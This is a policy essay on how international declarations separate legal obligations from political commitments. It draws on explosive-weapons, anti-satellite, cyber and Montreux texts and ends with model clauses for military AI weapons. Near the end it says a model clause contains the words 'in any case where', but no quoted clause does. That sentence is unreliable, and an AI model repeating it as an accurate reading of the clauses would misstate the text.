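In November 2022, more than eighty states endorsed a declaration in Dublin on the use of explosive weapons, such as artillery shells and large bombs, in populated areas. Its preamble recalls existing law, but its commitments mix law and policy. In one, states promise to "ensure" that their armed forces receive training in international humanitarian law, which states must already provide. In the next, they promise to "ensure" that those forces adopt practices to help avoid civilian harm, including by "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons in populated areas when harm to civilians is expected.

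IHL forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be *excessive* compared with the military advantage. The declaration refers to any expected harm. Suppose an army wants to shell an enemy headquarters in a town and expects to injure one passer-by. IHL would probably allow the attack if the headquarters is important enough. Whether the declaration asks the army to refrain depends on what "as appropriate" means. The sentence adds a good deal to IHL if the phrase means that armies should often hold back from attacks that IHL allows, but nothing if it means "as IHL requires".

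The United States and Britain endorsed the text while stressing that it created no new legal obligations. That leaves unclear whether the text asks for more than existing law does, since a promise can go beyond the law without creating a legal duty. Many campaigners understood it as a commitment to change how armies fight in cities.

Any effect on the battlefield is hard to find. Russia and Israel, which have used explosive weapons heavily in populated areas since 2022, did not endorse the declaration. The United States did, but three months earlier the Pentagon had published its own plan to reduce civilian harm, so the plan is not evidence that the declaration changed American policy.

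### Satellites: an open addition

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to have due regard for others' interests and to consult them before activities that may cause harmful interference, but it does not ban such tests outright. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of about 250 kilometres, and most of the debris fell back within weeks. A lawyer might find a test at that height lawful today, but the pledge would still forbid it.

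In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Two years later, fewer than forty states had made it. Of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The pledge required almost no change from countries such as Germany and Costa Rica, which had no such missiles. It required more of the United States, although no American test was known to be imminent.

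In the three years after the first pledge, no country is known to have carried out a destructive test. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were rare before 2022 and the countries that refused to make the pledge are not known to have carried one out either.

Russia and China complained that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves, and they preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space. This criticism is fair, since a state can keep the pledge and still build the missiles or use them in a war, but the pledge is clear about what it forbids.

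### The four approaches compared

| Text | How it handles the boundary | Does it ask for more than the law? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document, 2008 | Law and good practice in separate parts | Yes, in some good practices | 61 states support it; an industry code followed; gaps in accountability remain |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Disclaimer that norms do not limit lawful action | In requests for help; unclear for restraints | Lasting consensus and a permanent forum; hard topics left out |
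| Explosive weapons declaration, 2022 | Law and policy in one list | Depends on "as appropriate" | More than 80 endorsements; competing readings |
| Anti-satellite test pledges, since 2022 | A single open limit | Yes | Fewer than 40 pledges by late 2024; one of the four states that had destroyed satellites joined |

Four cases are too few, and their subjects too different, to show that one drafting method causes better results. But they show that a text can call for more than the law requires without changing legal obligations. The Montreux preface does this by stating that the document does not change *obligations*. The cyber disclaimer says instead that the norms do not limit lawful *action*, which weakens the restraints themselves.

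### Which lessons carry over to AI?

UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what diplomats can learn from cyber security for future talks on military AI, including lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

Some of the practical arrangements should transfer easily. In 2024 UN members opened a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident. A similar list would be useful if a naval drone malfunctioned near another country's ships, and states could set it up without first agreeing on the law. Experience with reviewing cyber weapons should help too. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* argues that this experience can show when armies should review AI tools that continue to learn, which the Geneva experts did not agree on.

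The cyber disclaimer should not appear in any AI text meant to restrict design. If a declaration banned autonomous weapons that target people but also said it did not limit any lawful action, a government could keep every such weapon it considered lawful.

Accountability also poses different problems for cyberattacks and AI weapons. The hardest question after a cyberattack is often which state was behind it, whereas investigators may know whose AI weapon hit an ambulance but not whether the fault lay in the software, the data or the officer's instructions. Asking for records of how a system chose its target is therefore more justified in a text on AI than in one on cyberattacks.

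The cyber norms are addressed to states, but private companies make many of the decisions about how AI systems work. Montreux is a better model because it sets out separate duties for the state that hires a company, the state where the company operates and the state where it is based. A declaration on military AI could likewise set out separate duties for the state that buys targeting software, the state where an army uses it and the state where the developer is based.

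The satellite pledges are harder to copy for AI. Other countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, but they cannot see from outside a data centre whether a model has a working off switch. Checking whether a signatory had kept even a clear limit on AI would often require disclosure or inspection.

### Three model clauses

A declaration could separate the three kinds of commitment even when they concern the same problem. The following clauses deal with weapons that search for targets by themselves. The first restates the law:

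> International humanitarian law requires each of us to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. This duty also applies when a weapon uses AI.

The second specifies it:

> When a weapon searches for targets in an area that civilians use, we will meet this duty by ensuring that an operator can stop it in time, or by another measure that protects civilians equally well.

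The third adds to it:

> As a political commitment, we will not let any weapon search for targets by itself for more than thirty minutes unless an operator can stop it, even where international law would permit this.

The second clause would let an army use a short timer instead of a radio link. The third would rule out a six-hour search over a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, even if a legal adviser would have approved it. Thirty minutes is a policy choice, and nobody could derive it from the duty in the first clause.

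The clause includes the words "in any case where" so that states that think the law already forbids such searches can sign without conceding that any are lawful. If the clause simply stated that the law permits them, an army that had carried one out could quote it in its defence.

The declaration should put the clauses under separate headings and say that it changes no legal obligations. It could also follow UNIDIR's *Insights into Cyberthreats and International Security in 2025* (2026), which uses "obligations" only for binding duties and "commitments" only for voluntary agreements.

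### Would anyone sign it?

One objection is that diplomats are often vague on purpose. Governments with very different military policies could endorse the Dublin declaration because it included the phrase "as appropriate". If its drafters had labelled the sentence containing that phrase as a restriction on lawful attacks, some defence ministries would probably have refused to endorse it. The satellite pledges offer similar evidence, since 155 states voted for the idea but fewer than forty had adopted it two years later.

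Some governments would refuse to sign a clearly worded text, but their signatures on a vague one may be worth little. If half the signatories think they have given up certain attacks and the other half think they have only restated the law, nobody can rely on the promise, and the disagreement will surface when somebody carries out such an attack. Labelling a new limit a political commitment can also reassure governments whose legal advisers worry that others will later claim it is customary law. The United States asked in Geneva for existing law to be kept clearly apart from everything else, and that separation would make additions safer to accept.

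Drafters can reduce this drawback by letting states endorse each clause separately. A government could then publicly accept the first two clauses and decline the third. Companies could sign a corresponding set of additions about the systems they build, without claiming to have a state's duties under IHL. Many governments might accept only the easy clauses and advertise that they had signed, so the published list should show which clauses each one accepted.

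Sometimes a vague text is still the better choice. The cyber norms gave rivals a reason to keep meeting, and after ten years those rivals had a permanent forum. If the immediate aim is to bring the United States and China into regular talks on AI, it may make sense to start with a text that restricts neither. Clear wording matters more once other states are expected to change their plans because of a promise, for instance by giving up a weapon or relying on a foreign government's safety tests.
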